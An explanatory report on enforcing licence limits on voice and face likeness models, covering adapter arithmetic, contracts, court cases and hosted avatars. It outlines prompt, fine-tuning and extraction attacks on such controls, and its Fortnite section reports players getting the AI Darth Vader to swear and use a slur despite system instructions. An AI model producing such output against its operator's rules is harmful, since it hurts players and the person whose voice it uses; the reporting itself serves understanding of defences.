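# Enforcing use limits on licensed likeness models

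## What a likeness licence limits, and where a limit can be enforced

A likeness model is a generative AI model, or an add-on to one, that reproduces the appearance or voice of a particular real person. For example, a model of an actor's voice can turn a typed script into a recording that the actor never made. Performers and the estates of dead performers now license such models, usually for far fewer uses than the models could serve, such as one film or one advertising campaign. The person or estate who grants the use is the licensor, and the party allowed to use the likeness is the licensee. The licence scope is the set of permitted uses, which a contract can define by project, content, channel, territory, time and the right to pass the model on.

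Both sides can look at a photograph before they sign a licence for it. A likeness model keeps generating new performances for as long as somebody runs it, and nobody has seen any of them at signing, so the licensor needs limits that apply during use. Software can enforce some of these limits, while others can be enforced only by a court. Which limits software can enforce depends largely on who holds the model. Developers who release general-purpose AI models under conditions of use have the same difficulty enforcing those conditions.

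### Voice clones, face adapters and hosted avatars

Voice clones come in two kinds, and the Turkish text-to-speech system in *Alania-2* (2026) offers both. An instant clone uses a short reference clip from the user, which a general model imitates with no change to its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). A "professional" clone requires training a small add-on. The system cuts the uploaded speech into pieces of 3 to 15 seconds, transcribes them, sets a tenth aside for testing and trains on the rest. About 80 seconds of speech can be enough, and more does not always help. One speaker's clone scored 0.72 for similarity after training on 78 seconds and 0.68 after training on 580. Training takes 84 to 126 seconds on one data-centre graphics chip and the whole job takes under five minutes, so a licensor can hardly count on cost or difficulty to keep copies rare.

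A face adapter does the same job for images. Its maker trains it on photographs of one person and adds it to a general-purpose image generator, called the base model. A user can then generate that person's face by including a name or code word in the prompt. Many face adapters circulate as released weights, which are files that the user holds and can run, alter or copy.

When an avatar runs on a hosted service, the weights stay on the provider's machines, and the customer sends in a script and gets back video or audio. *Now in Beta* (2025) describes a voice-only version from ACX, Audible's marketplace for audiobook production. A narrator submits a sample, ACX builds the replica, and the narrator accepts or declines each title and edits the pronunciation and pacing. Audible promises not to use the replica for anything else without the narrator's approval.

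Contracts define likeness models differently. The US performers' union SAG-AFTRA (2025), summarising its new contract for commercials, includes any computer program made from a performer's voice, image or performance that "can independently generate new performances". SAG-AFTRA's *Addendum to the 2022 Audio Commercials Contract* (2024), which governed voice replicas on the audio advert platform Narrativ, used the narrower wording "Voice Model trained on recordings" of specific people. Read literally, that excludes instant clones, which involve no training on the person, though the addendum also restricted what Narrativ could do with the recordings themselves. For video games, SAG-AFTRA (2025) objected to a definition that covered only replicas "objectively identifiable" as the performer, because game performers mostly play characters whom nobody would identify as them. Audiobook narrators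 who voice characters unlike themselves could make the same objection.

### The arithmetic of an adapter

Many likeness models that travel as files are adapters of a type called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A neural network keeps its weights in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. LoRA leaves an original matrix W₀ alone and adds a correction to it:

W = W₀ + αBA

If W₀ is a d × d matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × d, where the rank r is much smaller than d. The number α sets how strongly the correction applies. Training changes only A and B.

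For example, a layer with three inputs and three outputs could have a W₀ with rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a rank-1 adapter in which B is the column (1, 0, 2), A is the row (3, 0, −1) and α is 0.1. Multiplying B by A gives the rows (3, 0, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (6, 0, −2). Adding a tenth of that to W₀ gives the adapted matrix, with rows (1.3, 0, −0.1), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). The adapter stores six numbers to adjust a matrix of nine.

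An adapter saves little space on a small matrix but more on a larger one. A matrix 1,024 wide holds 1,048,576 numbers, and a rank-64 adapter for it holds 131,072, an eighth as many. Most matrices in a model usually get no adapter, which shrinks the total further. In *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026), a study of speech recognition, rank-64 adapters on 32 matrices held 4,194,304 numbers, or 0.205% of the model. At two bytes per number, the adapter file would be about 8 megabytes and the base model about 4 gigabytes. *Alania-2* uses rank 32 for its voices, which halves the count for a matrix of the same width.

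So a licensed voice may fit in an email attachment. It is also easy to combine with other adapters, because each adapter's correction is simply added to the base model's weights. Two adapters for the same base model give W₀ + α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂, and whoever holds the files picks both values of α. The voice-cloning design in *Fed-PISA* (2025) relies on this, using one adapter for the speaker's timbre and another for expressive style in the same model. Adapters can interfere with each other, so the results are not always good. But a holder can change what a licensed voice does by adding a second adapter, without training anything, and a clause against "further training" does not obviously forbid that. A careful licence would also forbid modification and combination.

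### One licence, clause by clause

Suppose an actor licenses her voice to a publisher. The publisher may use it for one audiobook series, in the United Kingdom and Ireland only, for 24 months. It may not generate political or sexual content, pass the voice model on, or train it further. The publisher sells the series through an app in which the voice reads the listener's name as part of the dedication. Members of the public can therefore type a few words for the voice to speak.

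Each clause needs some piece of information before anybody can enforce it, and the information turns up in different places.

| Clause | In the output | In the request | With a clock or an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| This series only | The words show; the purpose does not | The words show; the purpose does not | A declared project for each job |
| UK and Ireland only | No trace | At most, where the request came from | Store settings, customers' addresses |
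| 24 months | No reliable trace | No trace in the text | The date, checked at each request |
| No political or sexual content | Mostly audible | Mostly visible in the text | Little help |
| No passing on | Only if the licensee's copy carries its own hidden mark | No trace in the text | Who is logged in |
| No further training | Rarely | Bulk requests may be a hint | Whether anyone outside the provider can reach the weights |

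The content clause is probably the easiest to enforce for sexual material, because nearly all of a voice model's content is in the words. A filter can check the script before any audio exists, and a second filter can transcribe the audio and catch what the first one missed. Political content is harder. If the series is a thriller about an election, a stump speech is harmless in chapter nine but breaches the licence in a campaign advert. Real contracts use even vaguer wording. SAG-AFTRA's commercials contract requires explicit consent before a replica appears nude or partly nude, or in a way that "could be offensive to a reasonable person". A classifier can look for nudity, but whether something could offend a reasonable person is the kind of question people take to arbitration.

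"This series only" is a limit on purpose, so compliance depends on what somebody does with a recording after it is made. A publisher can partly enforce the limit by having the service hold the manuscript and generate speech only from that text. The 2026 US deal for film and television actors sets a similar limit by contract. Producers may alter a performance digitally without fresh consent so long as they stay within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) explains that "scripted" now refers only to a script the performer had received by the last day of performing the scene, which gives both sides a fixed document to compare against. The commercials contract uses the looser standard of a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use, and a single consent can cover further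 adverts only for the same advertiser and product line.

Another approach is to ask the performer every time. Narrativ had to obtain informed consent for each brand, and ACX lets the narrator turn down any title. Both arrangements address purpose before the audio exists, which is the only time a service can. Afterwards, someone can still use an authorised reading of a book chapter in a bank advert without changing the sound file.

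A limit on territory is harder to enforce than a limit on purpose, because not even a text can serve as a proxy for territory. An English recording sounds the same in Cork as in Chicago. Shops manage territory through settings. Under Audible's distribution agreement for ACX, the rights holder indicates the territory on the website, and ACX's *Voice Replica Production FAQ for rights holders* states that replica titles in the beta go to all eligible marketplaces that ACX serves. Those settings control where a shop sells the file but don't change the file itself. A limit on language would be easier to check, because anyone can hear which language a recording is in. The US film and television deal has such a limit. For productions that start shooting from July 2027, producers need the performer's consent before they use a replica to dub a performance into another language.

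Someone has to track the 24 months, and the contract has to say what must stop when they end. The actor may mean that the publisher must stop generating new recordings after two years. She may also mean that it must stop selling the old ones. A hosted service can enforce the first limit by refusing requests after a certain date, while the second depends on the shops. Neither limit can be enforced through a released file, because a user who holds the weights can run them at any time. The commercials contract relies on paperwork instead. After the producer's right to keep a replica expires, it has 90 days to delete every copy and certify the deletion in writing. The certificate has some legal value, since a false one would presumably count heavily against the producer. But it comes from the party that would be in breach, and no inspection can establish that an 8-megabyte file has no surviving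 copy.

A recording does not normally show whose computer made it, so it rarely reveals that a licensee has broken the clause against passing the model on. The US film and television deal again relies on the law to keep someone solvent responsible for a replica. According to the Association of Talent Agents, a producer who transfers a replica stays responsible for it unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner accepts the contract's protections in writing. A ban on further training can be enforced if the provider keeps the weights, because customers then cannot train the model. Customers who have the weights can train it on their own machines, and the provider is unlikely to find out.

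### The 2026 UK agreement on digital replicas

In November 2026 Equity, the British performers' union, received an offer from Pact, the trade body for film and television producers, that defines its scope much as the invented licence does. The Canary (2026) reported that as recently as June their agreement contained no AI protections, and that Equity was seeking the terms US actors had just won. Equity had some leverage because, in an indicative ballot in December 2025, 99.6% of those voting said they were prepared to refuse digital scanning on set, on a turnout of 75.1%.

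The central change is that contracts will make clear that a producer obtains permission for a specific project, where previously it might have sought "blanket consent" to an actor's replica, according to Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their 'digital replicas'* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that performers would be paid when producers use their replicas. Producers would have to limit access to people with a legitimate business need, and could not use a replica during a strike where the use requires consent. Equity had also sought informed consent for the use of performances to train AI systems, but told members that the offer contains no explicit protection on that point.

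Almost 8,000 members had until noon on 30 November to vote on these terms, and the union recommended a yes (Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*). If approved, the agreement would run from January 2027 to the end of 2029. A contract matters more in Britain than it might elsewhere, because UK law gives people no general right to their own image.

Enforcing most of the reported terms requires knowing who is using the model or when. Limiting access to people with a business need requires identifying whoever asks for it. The strike clause requires a way to suspend access and later restore it, which is simple on a hosted service but has no equivalent for a file on a visual-effects contractor's hard drive. Requiring consent for each project works like the purpose clause. An honest producer knows exactly when to ask again, and the actor can point to a clear breach if the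 producer doesn't. But nothing in the footage would show an outsider which project the permission was for.

### Controls, attacks and attackers

Four technical controls might hold a likeness model to its licence. An access control is a check on who may run the model, or on which requests and outputs may pass. It suits limits that must be checked against a clock, an account or a manuscript, but it works only where somebody other than the user runs the model. A model-level restriction is a change to the weights meant to stop the model from producing certain content. It is attractive for released weights because it is part of the file, but it can only address clauses about content, since the weights contain no information about things like the current date.

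Unlearning removes something a model has already learned. In image generators it is usually called concept erasure, which means changing the weights so that the model no longer produces a named person, object or style. It matters to a licensor when the base model itself has learned the person's face. If the likeness is in a separate adapter, deleting the adapter is enough. Erasure persistence is the degree to which an erased concept stays erased after further training.

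A watermark is a hidden signal, in the outputs or in the weights, that a detector can read. The usual measure is bit accuracy, the share of hidden bits that the detector reads correctly, and random guessing gives 0.5. If every licensee's copy carries a different watermark, the mark serves as a licensee fingerprint, and a leaked copy can be traced to its source. A watermark supplies evidence but does not prevent misuse. It is the only control here that could help enforce the clause against passing the model on after someone has already shared the file.

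Attacks on these controls require different kinds of access. In a prompt attack, the attacker words a request so that the model produces what it was meant to refuse, which requires only the ability to send requests. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker trains a restricted model further until the restriction weakens or disappears. The simplest version requires the model's weights. In an extraction attack, the attacker rebuilds the model's ability from its outputs, without the weights and sometimes without an account.

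Enforcement also depends on who breaks the limit. A publisher that oversteps its licence by using the actor's voice for a second series, or for a bank, usually doesn't need to attack anything. It has a valid login or file, and its request looks ordinary. The breach lies in the purpose, as the voice actors alleged in the lawsuit Lehrman v. Lovo. This is where technical controls are weakest and legal action is most effective, because the publisher signed the contract and can be located.

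Users of the licensee's product, by contrast, have signed nothing with the actor and may be impossible to trace, but they can reach the model only through the publisher's app. If a listener types an obscene sentence into the box meant for a name, the publisher can filter both the text and the audio. These filters apply to every attempt, and the publisher can improve them after each failure. Limiting the name to thirty characters would prevent much of this misuse.

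A stranger may have got the model file from a leak, a former contractor or a public download site. Account checks and time limits no longer apply. Any remaining protection is in the weights, and the stranger can test it, train against it and add other adapters to the model, in private and for as long as they like. If a licensee fingerprint survives this, it identifies the publisher whose copy got out. That may be more useful to the actor than the stranger's name, because she can sue the publisher, but not the stranger, for breach of contract.

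Someone who never gets the file can still try extraction. The audiobooks contain many hours of clean speech in a single voice, and *Alania-2* needs about 80 seconds of speech. The publisher could therefore comply with every clause of the licence and still sell more than enough material to clone her voice.

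## Lehrman v. Lovo: voices used beyond the agreed purpose

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, sold short voice recordings after the buyer promised to use them only for limited purposes. They never licensed a likeness model to anyone. They allege that the buyer, a text-to-speech company called Lovo, then cloned their voices and offered the clones to its subscribers.

In *Opinion and Order*, Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025) ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss the suit. At that stage, a judge takes the facts in the complaint as true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The facts in the opinion are therefore the actors' version, which no court has tested.

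### What the actors were told

Lovo approached both actors through Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, without giving its name. In October 2019 a user called "tomlsg", whom the actors identify as Lovo's co-founder Tom Lee, asked Sage for recordings. When she asked what they were for, the user replied that they were test scripts for radio adverts and that nobody outside the company would hear them. She asked specifically about broadcast, got the same answer, and delivered the files for $400.

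In May 2020 another anonymous user, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, hired Lehrman to record for "research purposes". Lehrman asked the user to guarantee that the scripts would serve only that research project and to confirm that nobody would repurpose them in a different order. He got both assurances, sent the files and received $1,200.

According to the actors, Lovo sold the clones under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". Kyle Snow was the software's default voice and appeared in Lovo's adverts and tutorials. At an investor event in spring 2020, Lovo played a clip of Sage's real voice beside her clone. It also told paying subscribers that they had full commercial rights to everything they generated.

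The actors found out by chance, and might not have if a podcast's producers had picked a different Lovo voice. On 11 July 2023, three years after Lehrman's recording, they listened to an episode of *Deadline Strike Talk* and heard an artificial narrator who sounded just like him. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had cooperated on the podcast, confirmed that the narration came from a paid Lovo subscription. The actors looked into Lovo only after this confirmation, and Sage then discovered a clone of her own voice.

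The court describes no technical control. The actors sent ordinary audio files, as the job required, and the limits on use were stated in chat messages. It is hard to see how software could have enforced those limits, since Lovo ran the service and would also have run any access control. A watermark in the generated speech might have exposed the clones sooner, but Lovo would have had to add it, unless a watermark in the original recordings had survived the cloning.

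When the actors' lawyers complained in August 2023, Lovo replied that its use of the voices was "fully permissioned", that they hardly sold and that it had removed them anyway. The actors say both voices remained available.

### The claims that survived

The chat messages mattered because New York requires a signed writing for contracts that the parties cannot perform within a year, and Oetken held that an indefinite restriction on use falls under that rule. Lovo argued that messages from accounts with made-up names were not enough. Oetken disagreed, at least for the purposes of the motion, because the messages described the recordings, the price and the limits on use, and a screen name can serve as a signature.

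Lovo also relied on Fiverr's terms of service, which give buyers broad rights in the work they pay for. But the terms have separate rules for voice-overs. A basic purchase covers any purpose except commercials, and a buyer who wants to promote a product must pay for an upgrade, which Lovo admitted it had not bought. Training a model is not obviously a commercial, so without the chat messages Lovo would have had a respectable argument that it was licensed to train on the recordings. The actors' persistent questions may have saved that part of their case. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet took the opinion as a reminder of the hazards of not contracting properly with people one doesn't employ (*AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, 2025).

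The actors also have a claim that does not depend on any contract. Sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law forbid using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that the law did not cover digital copies of living people, because a 2021 amendment mentions digital replicas only of the dead. Oetken rejected this argument, noting that New York's highest court had already applied the law to computer-generated images of living people.

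His ruling on timing may matter more for likeness models. Claims under these sections expire a year after publication, and Lovo had published the voices well over a year before the suit. But republication restarts that period, and he found it plausible that this exception applied because the software kept producing new clips in the actors' voices. A model still in service may therefore remain open to claims for longer than an old photograph in an advert.

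Copyright law helped the actors much less. Copyright in a sound recording covers the actual recorded sounds, and the US statute expressly excludes new recordings that imitate them, so a clone speaking new words does not infringe, however good the imitation. Sage kept one copyright claim, over the real clip in the investor presentation. The complaint never explained what training was, so Oetken dismissed the claim that training infringed copyright, but he let the actors try again.

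The trademark claims failed because trademark law protects signs that show buyers where a product comes from, and the actors' voices were the product they sold. If the law protected the voices themselves, the judge reasoned, Lehrman could sue a newcomer who happened to sound like him. The fraud claim also failed, because New York normally treats a promise that someone never meant to keep as a matter for contract law. A consumer-protection claim survived on the ground that Lovo had promised its subscribers commercial rights that New York law did not let it give.

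### A suit halted by bankruptcy

The actors rewrote their training claim, and Lovo asked the court to dismiss it again in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The court had planned a hearing for 16 June 2026. On 27 May, Lovo filed for liquidation under Chapter 7 of US bankruptcy law, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). Such a filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company, and Oetken stayed the case the next day.

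Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that Lovo put its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities figure can hardly include much for the actors' claims. The stay also bars outsiders from taking control of the bankrupt company's property. If Lovo still has the clones, they may count as property, and the actors could need the bankruptcy court's permission to force their deletion.

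### When an edited picture becomes a new one

Lovo allegedly ignored narrow limits, whereas the parties in a 2026 suit against Rainbow USA, a fast-fashion retailer, disagree about whether there were any limits. The model Francheska Pujols posed for Rainbow under a release she signed in September 2024. She says the company later used AI to put her into pictures for which she never posed. PetaPixel's *Model Sues Fashion Brand After it AI-Generated Pictures of Her* (2026) reproduced an original photograph of her in a yellow dress against a plain background and an AI image of her sitting in the same dress at an outdoor fruit market. Other images show her in suggestive poses.

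Pujols accepts that Rainbow could modify the existing photographs. According to the summary of her complaint in Loeb & Loeb's *When Does an AI Alteration Become a New Depiction?* (2026), she denies that this permission covered new depictions with different poses, clothing and settings. She also alleges that the agreement expired on 15 March 2025, according to Inside Retail's *Will AI-generated models become the norm in retail?*.

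Rainbow's reply relies on the wording of the release. The Fashion Law's *Rainbow Says Existing Model Releases Already Cover AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes the release as permitting use of her images "cropped or altered, without restriction as to changes or transformations". The release also allows composites and waives her right to approve the finished advert. Rainbow argues that because the release mentions no technology, it permits AI as much as Photoshop.

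A court could well take "without restriction" literally. Pujols's best argument is probably that the right to alter a photograph ends when hardly any of the original remains. Retouchers have replaced backgrounds for decades, so the fruit market alone may not make the image a new depiction. It is easier to argue that a body in a pose she never took does. A technical control could not have settled this, because someone would first have had to decide which edits to block.

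Pujols first sued on 22 May, and Ejoh (2026) reported on 10 June that she had dropped the case to seek a private settlement. She seems to have filed again, since The Fashion Law dates the current suit to June. Rainbow moved to dismiss the current suit on 8 July.

### State rules against vague replica clauses

California and New York have both legislated against vague consent to digital replicas. The California rule is in section 927 of the Labor Code and the New York rule in section 5-302 of the General Obligations Law. Under both, a clause in a contract for someone's services is unenforceable if it meets all of these conditions:

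- It lets a digital replica do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It lacks a reasonably specific description of how the other side will use the replica.
- The person had neither a lawyer negotiating the replica rights nor a union agreement that covers them.

The rules apply to new replica performances from January 2025. California adds an exception under which a clause without a specific description can still be enforceable if the use fits the contract and the fundamental character of the original recording or photography.

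A clause fails only if it meets every condition, so a star with a lawyer can still sign away almost everything in one vague sentence. The rules mainly help people who sign a standard form alone. Pujols may be one of them, if she had no lawyer and if a court treats the AI pictures as a replacement for another photo shoot. Loeb & Loeb does not list the New York rule among her claims. The rule would have added little for Lehrman and Sage because their terms were already specific.

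Striking out a clause removes the licensee's defence that the performer consented, but it does not disable the model, and the performer still needs a separate right to sue on, such as the one in Sections 50 and 51. The rules also let the parties decide how narrow the permission should be, whereas the 2026 UK actors' agreement would require permission for each project.

### People who signed nothing

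A contract generally binds only the people who made it, a principle lawyers call privity, so the actor with the audiobook licence has no contract claim against a stranger who downloads her leaked voice model. Trade-secret law may apply to someone who knows the file was stolen, but only while the file is still secret, and it won't stay secret for long on a public download site.

Statutes like New York's fill part of this gap. Oetken observed that Lovo's subscribers could be liable under Sections 50 and 51, even though they had never dealt with the actors and Lovo had assured them they had full rights. The podcast's producers were presumably in that position. But the law covers only advertising and trade within New York, and it exempts newsworthy uses. It probably doesn't cover someone who downloads a voice model and plays with it at home.

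A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act (short for Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe), would go further by giving every individual a property right in digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Donaldson (2026) explains that people and companies would be liable for producing or distributing an unauthorised replica. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) adds that the bill would prohibit offering a product or service primarily designed to create such replicas, and would require online platforms to remove them. Music Business Worldwide's *NO FAKES* reports that platforms could face costs of $750,000 per deepfake.

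The stranger with the leaked file would therefore risk liability as soon as they generated a recording, even if they had never signed a contract. It is less clear whether sharing the file would be unlawful. An adapter made to imitate a singer without permission, unlike a general-purpose voice generator, looks like a product designed for unauthorised replicas. The leaked audiobook model falls between the two, because its maker designed it for authorised recordings and only the person now sharing it intends another use.

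The bill still needs to pass the Senate and the House and get the President's signature before it becomes law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June 2026, although Ted Cruz and two other Republicans raised free-speech concerns. On 30 September, Cruz alone blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

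### Whether section 1201 protects a built-in restriction

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute, which is already in force, could also apply to a third party. It prohibits circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools for doing so. Circumvention includes removing, deactivating or impairing the measure. Anyone injured by a violation may sue, which might include an actor even if the developer owns any copyright in the model. Statutory damages range from $200 to $2,500 for each act.

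The difficulty is that the measure must control access to the work. It does so if people ordinarily need to apply some information or process, with the copyright owner's authority, to get at the work. An encrypted adapter that opens only with a licence key fits this well. A model-level restriction does not, because it changes what the model does without keeping anybody out of it. If a developer alters a voice model so that it no longer produces sexual speech and then hands over the file, the recipient can still open it, copy it and read every number in it.

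A federal appeals court rejected a similar claim in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004). Lexmark's printers ran an authentication check that blocked rival toner cartridges, and Lexmark argued that the check controlled access to the printer's software. Because anyone who owned a printer could read that software from its memory, the court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door had no lock.

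Another appeals court was more generous in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), which concerned a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically. Players already had the game's code on their own computers, but the court held that Blizzard's detection software controlled access to the live game world they experienced through the server. By analogy, a developer could argue that a model's behaviour is distinct from its stored weights, and that a fine-tuning attack deactivates the measure protecting that behaviour. The analogy is weak for a released file because the user can run the model without going through a server. Another difference is that people had written and drawn Blizzard's game world, while the speech the developer wants to prevent does not exist until somebody generates it.

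Section 1201 also protects only copyrighted works, and model weights may not qualify because an automatic process sets their values. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), argue that weights are largely uncopyrightable and that anti-circumvention law offers developers limited help. A developer could answer that people chose the training material, but this is not very convincing for a voice adapter that took under five minutes to train. The developer could also bundle the weights with ordinary software that copyright does protect.

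In 2024, during its three-yearly review of exemptions to section 1201, the US Copyright Office considered a request from researchers to get around controls on generative AI systems to study bias and other harmful outputs. The Office recommended against an exemption because it found that the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, such as the power to close accounts, which an exemption would not solve. This gives some support to the view that a prompt attack on a hosted service is usually not circumvention. It has little bearing on fine-tuning a released model, and a refusal to grant an exemption does not establish that the conduct was lawful without one.

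A licensor who wants to rely on section 1201 would therefore do better to insist on encryption or a login than on a retrained model, although encryption protects a file only until someone with a key makes an unencrypted copy.

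## Hosted replicas: Fortnite's Darth Vader, Meta's celebrity voices and Sora

Putting a model behind a login keeps users from getting the model file, but they can still choose what to ask the model for. In 2025 Epic Games, Meta and OpenAI each let the public use real people's voices or faces through a hosted service. Without access to the weights, users got material that the people portrayed, or their families, would probably not have approved. They typed or spoke their requests, and some did not need to trick the model.

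### How Vader answered a player

On 16 May 2025 Epic Games added Darth Vader, the Star Wars villain, to its online game Fortnite as a character who could hold a conversation. A squad that defeated him could recruit him, then press a button to talk to him. He replied in the voice of James Earl Jones, who voiced Vader in the films and died in 2024.

Jones's estate had given permission. Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025) includes a statement from his family, who hoped old and new fans would enjoy the character. According to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*, Jones had reportedly signed over the AI rights to his voice before he died. In 2022 he had worked with the Ukrainian firm Respeecher on a younger version of his voice for a Star Wars television show.

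The player's speech went to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose language model from Google, which generated Vader's reply as text. ElevenLabs' speech model, Flash v2.5, then converted the text to audio in a clone of Jones's voice. Because this kind of speech model voices whatever text it receives, any limit on what Jones's voice could say had to take effect before the text reached the speech model or in a check on the audio afterwards.

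Epic told Game File that it had built "system instructions and filters" to prevent replies that broke its rules or could harm players. System instructions are text that an operator gives a language model before a conversation to tell it how to behave. They strongly influence the model but do not guarantee its behavior, because the model processes them together with the player's words, which can outweigh them. A filter is a separate program that can block a reply regardless of what led the model to write it.

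Someone who examined Fortnite's code found bans on sexual and romantic language, politics, negative body image, human trafficking and other subjects. GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025) cites a leaker's version of the rules, in which Vader must "never say or repeat any offensive word".

### Swearing, slurs and puns

Vader went live at 7:00 a.m. Eastern time. By 8:30 people were sharing a clip in which he swore, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025). The player had sworn at him first, and Vader repeated the word while disapproving of it. About 40 minutes later, another player posted a clip in which Vader used a homophobic slur after a question that played on a double meaning. PC Gamer also saw signs that players could get him to say joke names that look innocent in writing but sound obscene when read aloud.

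A list of forbidden words, applied to the text before it reached the voice model, should have stopped the swearing. If the leaked instructions are accurate, Epic had told the language model not to repeat offensive words, but it repeated them anyway. Epic's filters evidently let the swearing through too. A word list could also have caught the slur, but it would then have blocked harmless uses of the same word.

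Puns are harder to filter because the text contains no forbidden word and is obscene only when spoken. Transcribing the finished audio may not help, since the transcription software could easily produce the innocent spelling again. The audiobook publisher would face this problem with the names that listeners type in, so its text and audio filters would stop an obscene sentence more reliably than a name that only sounds obscene.

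A player needed only a microphone and a Fortnite account for these attacks, and the first success came within 90 minutes of launch. GamesRadar+ could not tell how the player had obtained the slur or whether anyone had edited the clip. Epic's reply to the post largely resolves that doubt, because the company accepted that Vader had been responding to the player's prompt and said it had changed the system so that he should not respond that way again.

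Some of Vader's replies raised questions about the license's scope without breaking any content rule. Game File describes a clip in which he stands near an officially licensed Jeep and tells the player that the Force is a better ally. The joke did Jeep little harm, but it expressed an opinion about a real company's product in a dead actor's voice, and no human had written or approved the line. Because the contract is not public, it is unclear whether Jones's estate had agreed to unscripted remarks about other companies' products.

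### How fast Epic patched the character

Epic announced at 11:19 that it had pushed a hotfix (an urgent change to a live service) for the swearing, less than three hours after the clip began to circulate. In a statement quoted by GamesRadar+, Epic said the fix came less than 30 minutes after the swearing happened in the game. Both figures can be right, since Epic may have made the fix well before announcing it.

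If Epic fixed the swearing within half an hour, as it said, the fix was probably running by 9:00. The slur clip appeared at about 9:10, so the first fix would have failed to prevent the second incident, unless the player had recorded the clip earlier. Epic's second hotfix dealt with the particular exchange that had produced the slur. Taylor-Hill reported in *Epic is Rushing To Patch AI Darth Vader Slurs in Fortnite* that players kept finding workarounds.

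Epic could repair a failure within hours, possibly within minutes, but each repair covered little more than the failure that prompted it. Epic could act quickly because the instructions and filters were separate from the clone of Jones's voice. It could change either one without altering the clone, and the change applied to every player at once.

Epic also penalised players who repeatedly tried to make Vader break the rules. He would leave the squad, and they could not recruit him again in that session. As Epic described it, the penalty ended with the session, so a player could try again in a new one. Children under 13, or under their country's age of digital consent where that is higher, needed a parent's permission to talk to him.

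Vader was hard to restrict because players could talk to him about anything. The audiobook publisher has an easier job because its voice reads a fixed manuscript and one short name. Epic could have prevented nearly all of these failures by limiting Vader to lines that a writer had approved in advance, but then he could not have held an open conversation.

### The union's labour charge

On 19 May, three days after the launch, SAG-AFTRA (2025) filed an unfair labour practice charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces collective bargaining law. The charge was against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that is party to the union's contract for Fortnite. The union alleged that Llama had replaced its members' work with AI-generated voices without giving notice or offering to bargain.

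SAG-AFTRA was defending other actors, who had previously imitated Vader's rhythm and tone in video games and whose work the clone now did. The union did not complain about the slurs or dispute the estate's right to license Jones's voice, and in a separate statement it welcomed the control that members and their estates have over digital replicas. The law firm Proskauer likewise read the dispute as being about process, not the technology itself.

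The union would therefore have filed the same charge even if Vader had never sworn. The estate could consent on Jones's behalf, but it could not bargain for the actors the clone replaced, and filtering the clone's words does not help them. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) relayed posts on X that the union had withdrawn the charge by the end of July, a few weeks after its members approved a new video game contract. Neither the union nor Epic had confirmed the withdrawal.

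### Epic's tool for outside creators

Epic has since offered a similar combination of models to people outside the company who build their own games, called islands, inside Fortnite. In April 2026 it released an experimental tool that lets these creators add characters who hold unscripted conversations. The creator describes a character in a prompt and chooses a voice. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then writes the replies and an ElevenLabs model speaks them, according to Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026).

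This makes Epic's job harder. Epic wrote Vader's instructions, and players supplied only their half of the conversation. A creator now writes the character's instructions too, so an attacker can use both the instructions and the conversation. Creators can also have the game change a character's prompt during play, so anyone who reviewed the prompt beforehand would not have seen every version.

Epic has added its own safety layers to the language model and written new rules for creators. They may not build a character that gives medical or mental health guidance, acts as a romantic partner, or is designed to get around the content restrictions. Epic can ban the accounts of creators who break these rules. A ban is a more serious penalty than a player's loss of Vader for one session, because a creator may have spent months building an island.

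In July 2026, Epic added ready-made voices for 36 Fortnite characters and announced that creators could publish islands with talking characters from July 30. Professional actors recorded the voices "specifically for use in developer-made islands", according to Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026). The actors agreed that Epic could develop voice models from the recordings.

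That limit restricts the channel where the voices may appear, and hosting suits it well because Epic can decline to offer the voices anywhere else as long as it alone runs the models. 3DM's *《堡垒之夜》开始为NPC加入AI语音 即将推出对话功能* (2026) reported that Epic next planned to work with the performers' guilds and with the actors who had originally voiced some of the characters. It was unclear whether the actors behind the new voices belonged to a union.

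### Celebrity voices in Meta's assistant

Players had to get around Epic's rules, whereas Meta had reportedly loosened its own. Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, had nearly a billion monthly users by May 2025. It could hold live conversations in a choice of voices, including those of the actors Kristen Bell and Judi Dench and the wrestler and actor John Cena.

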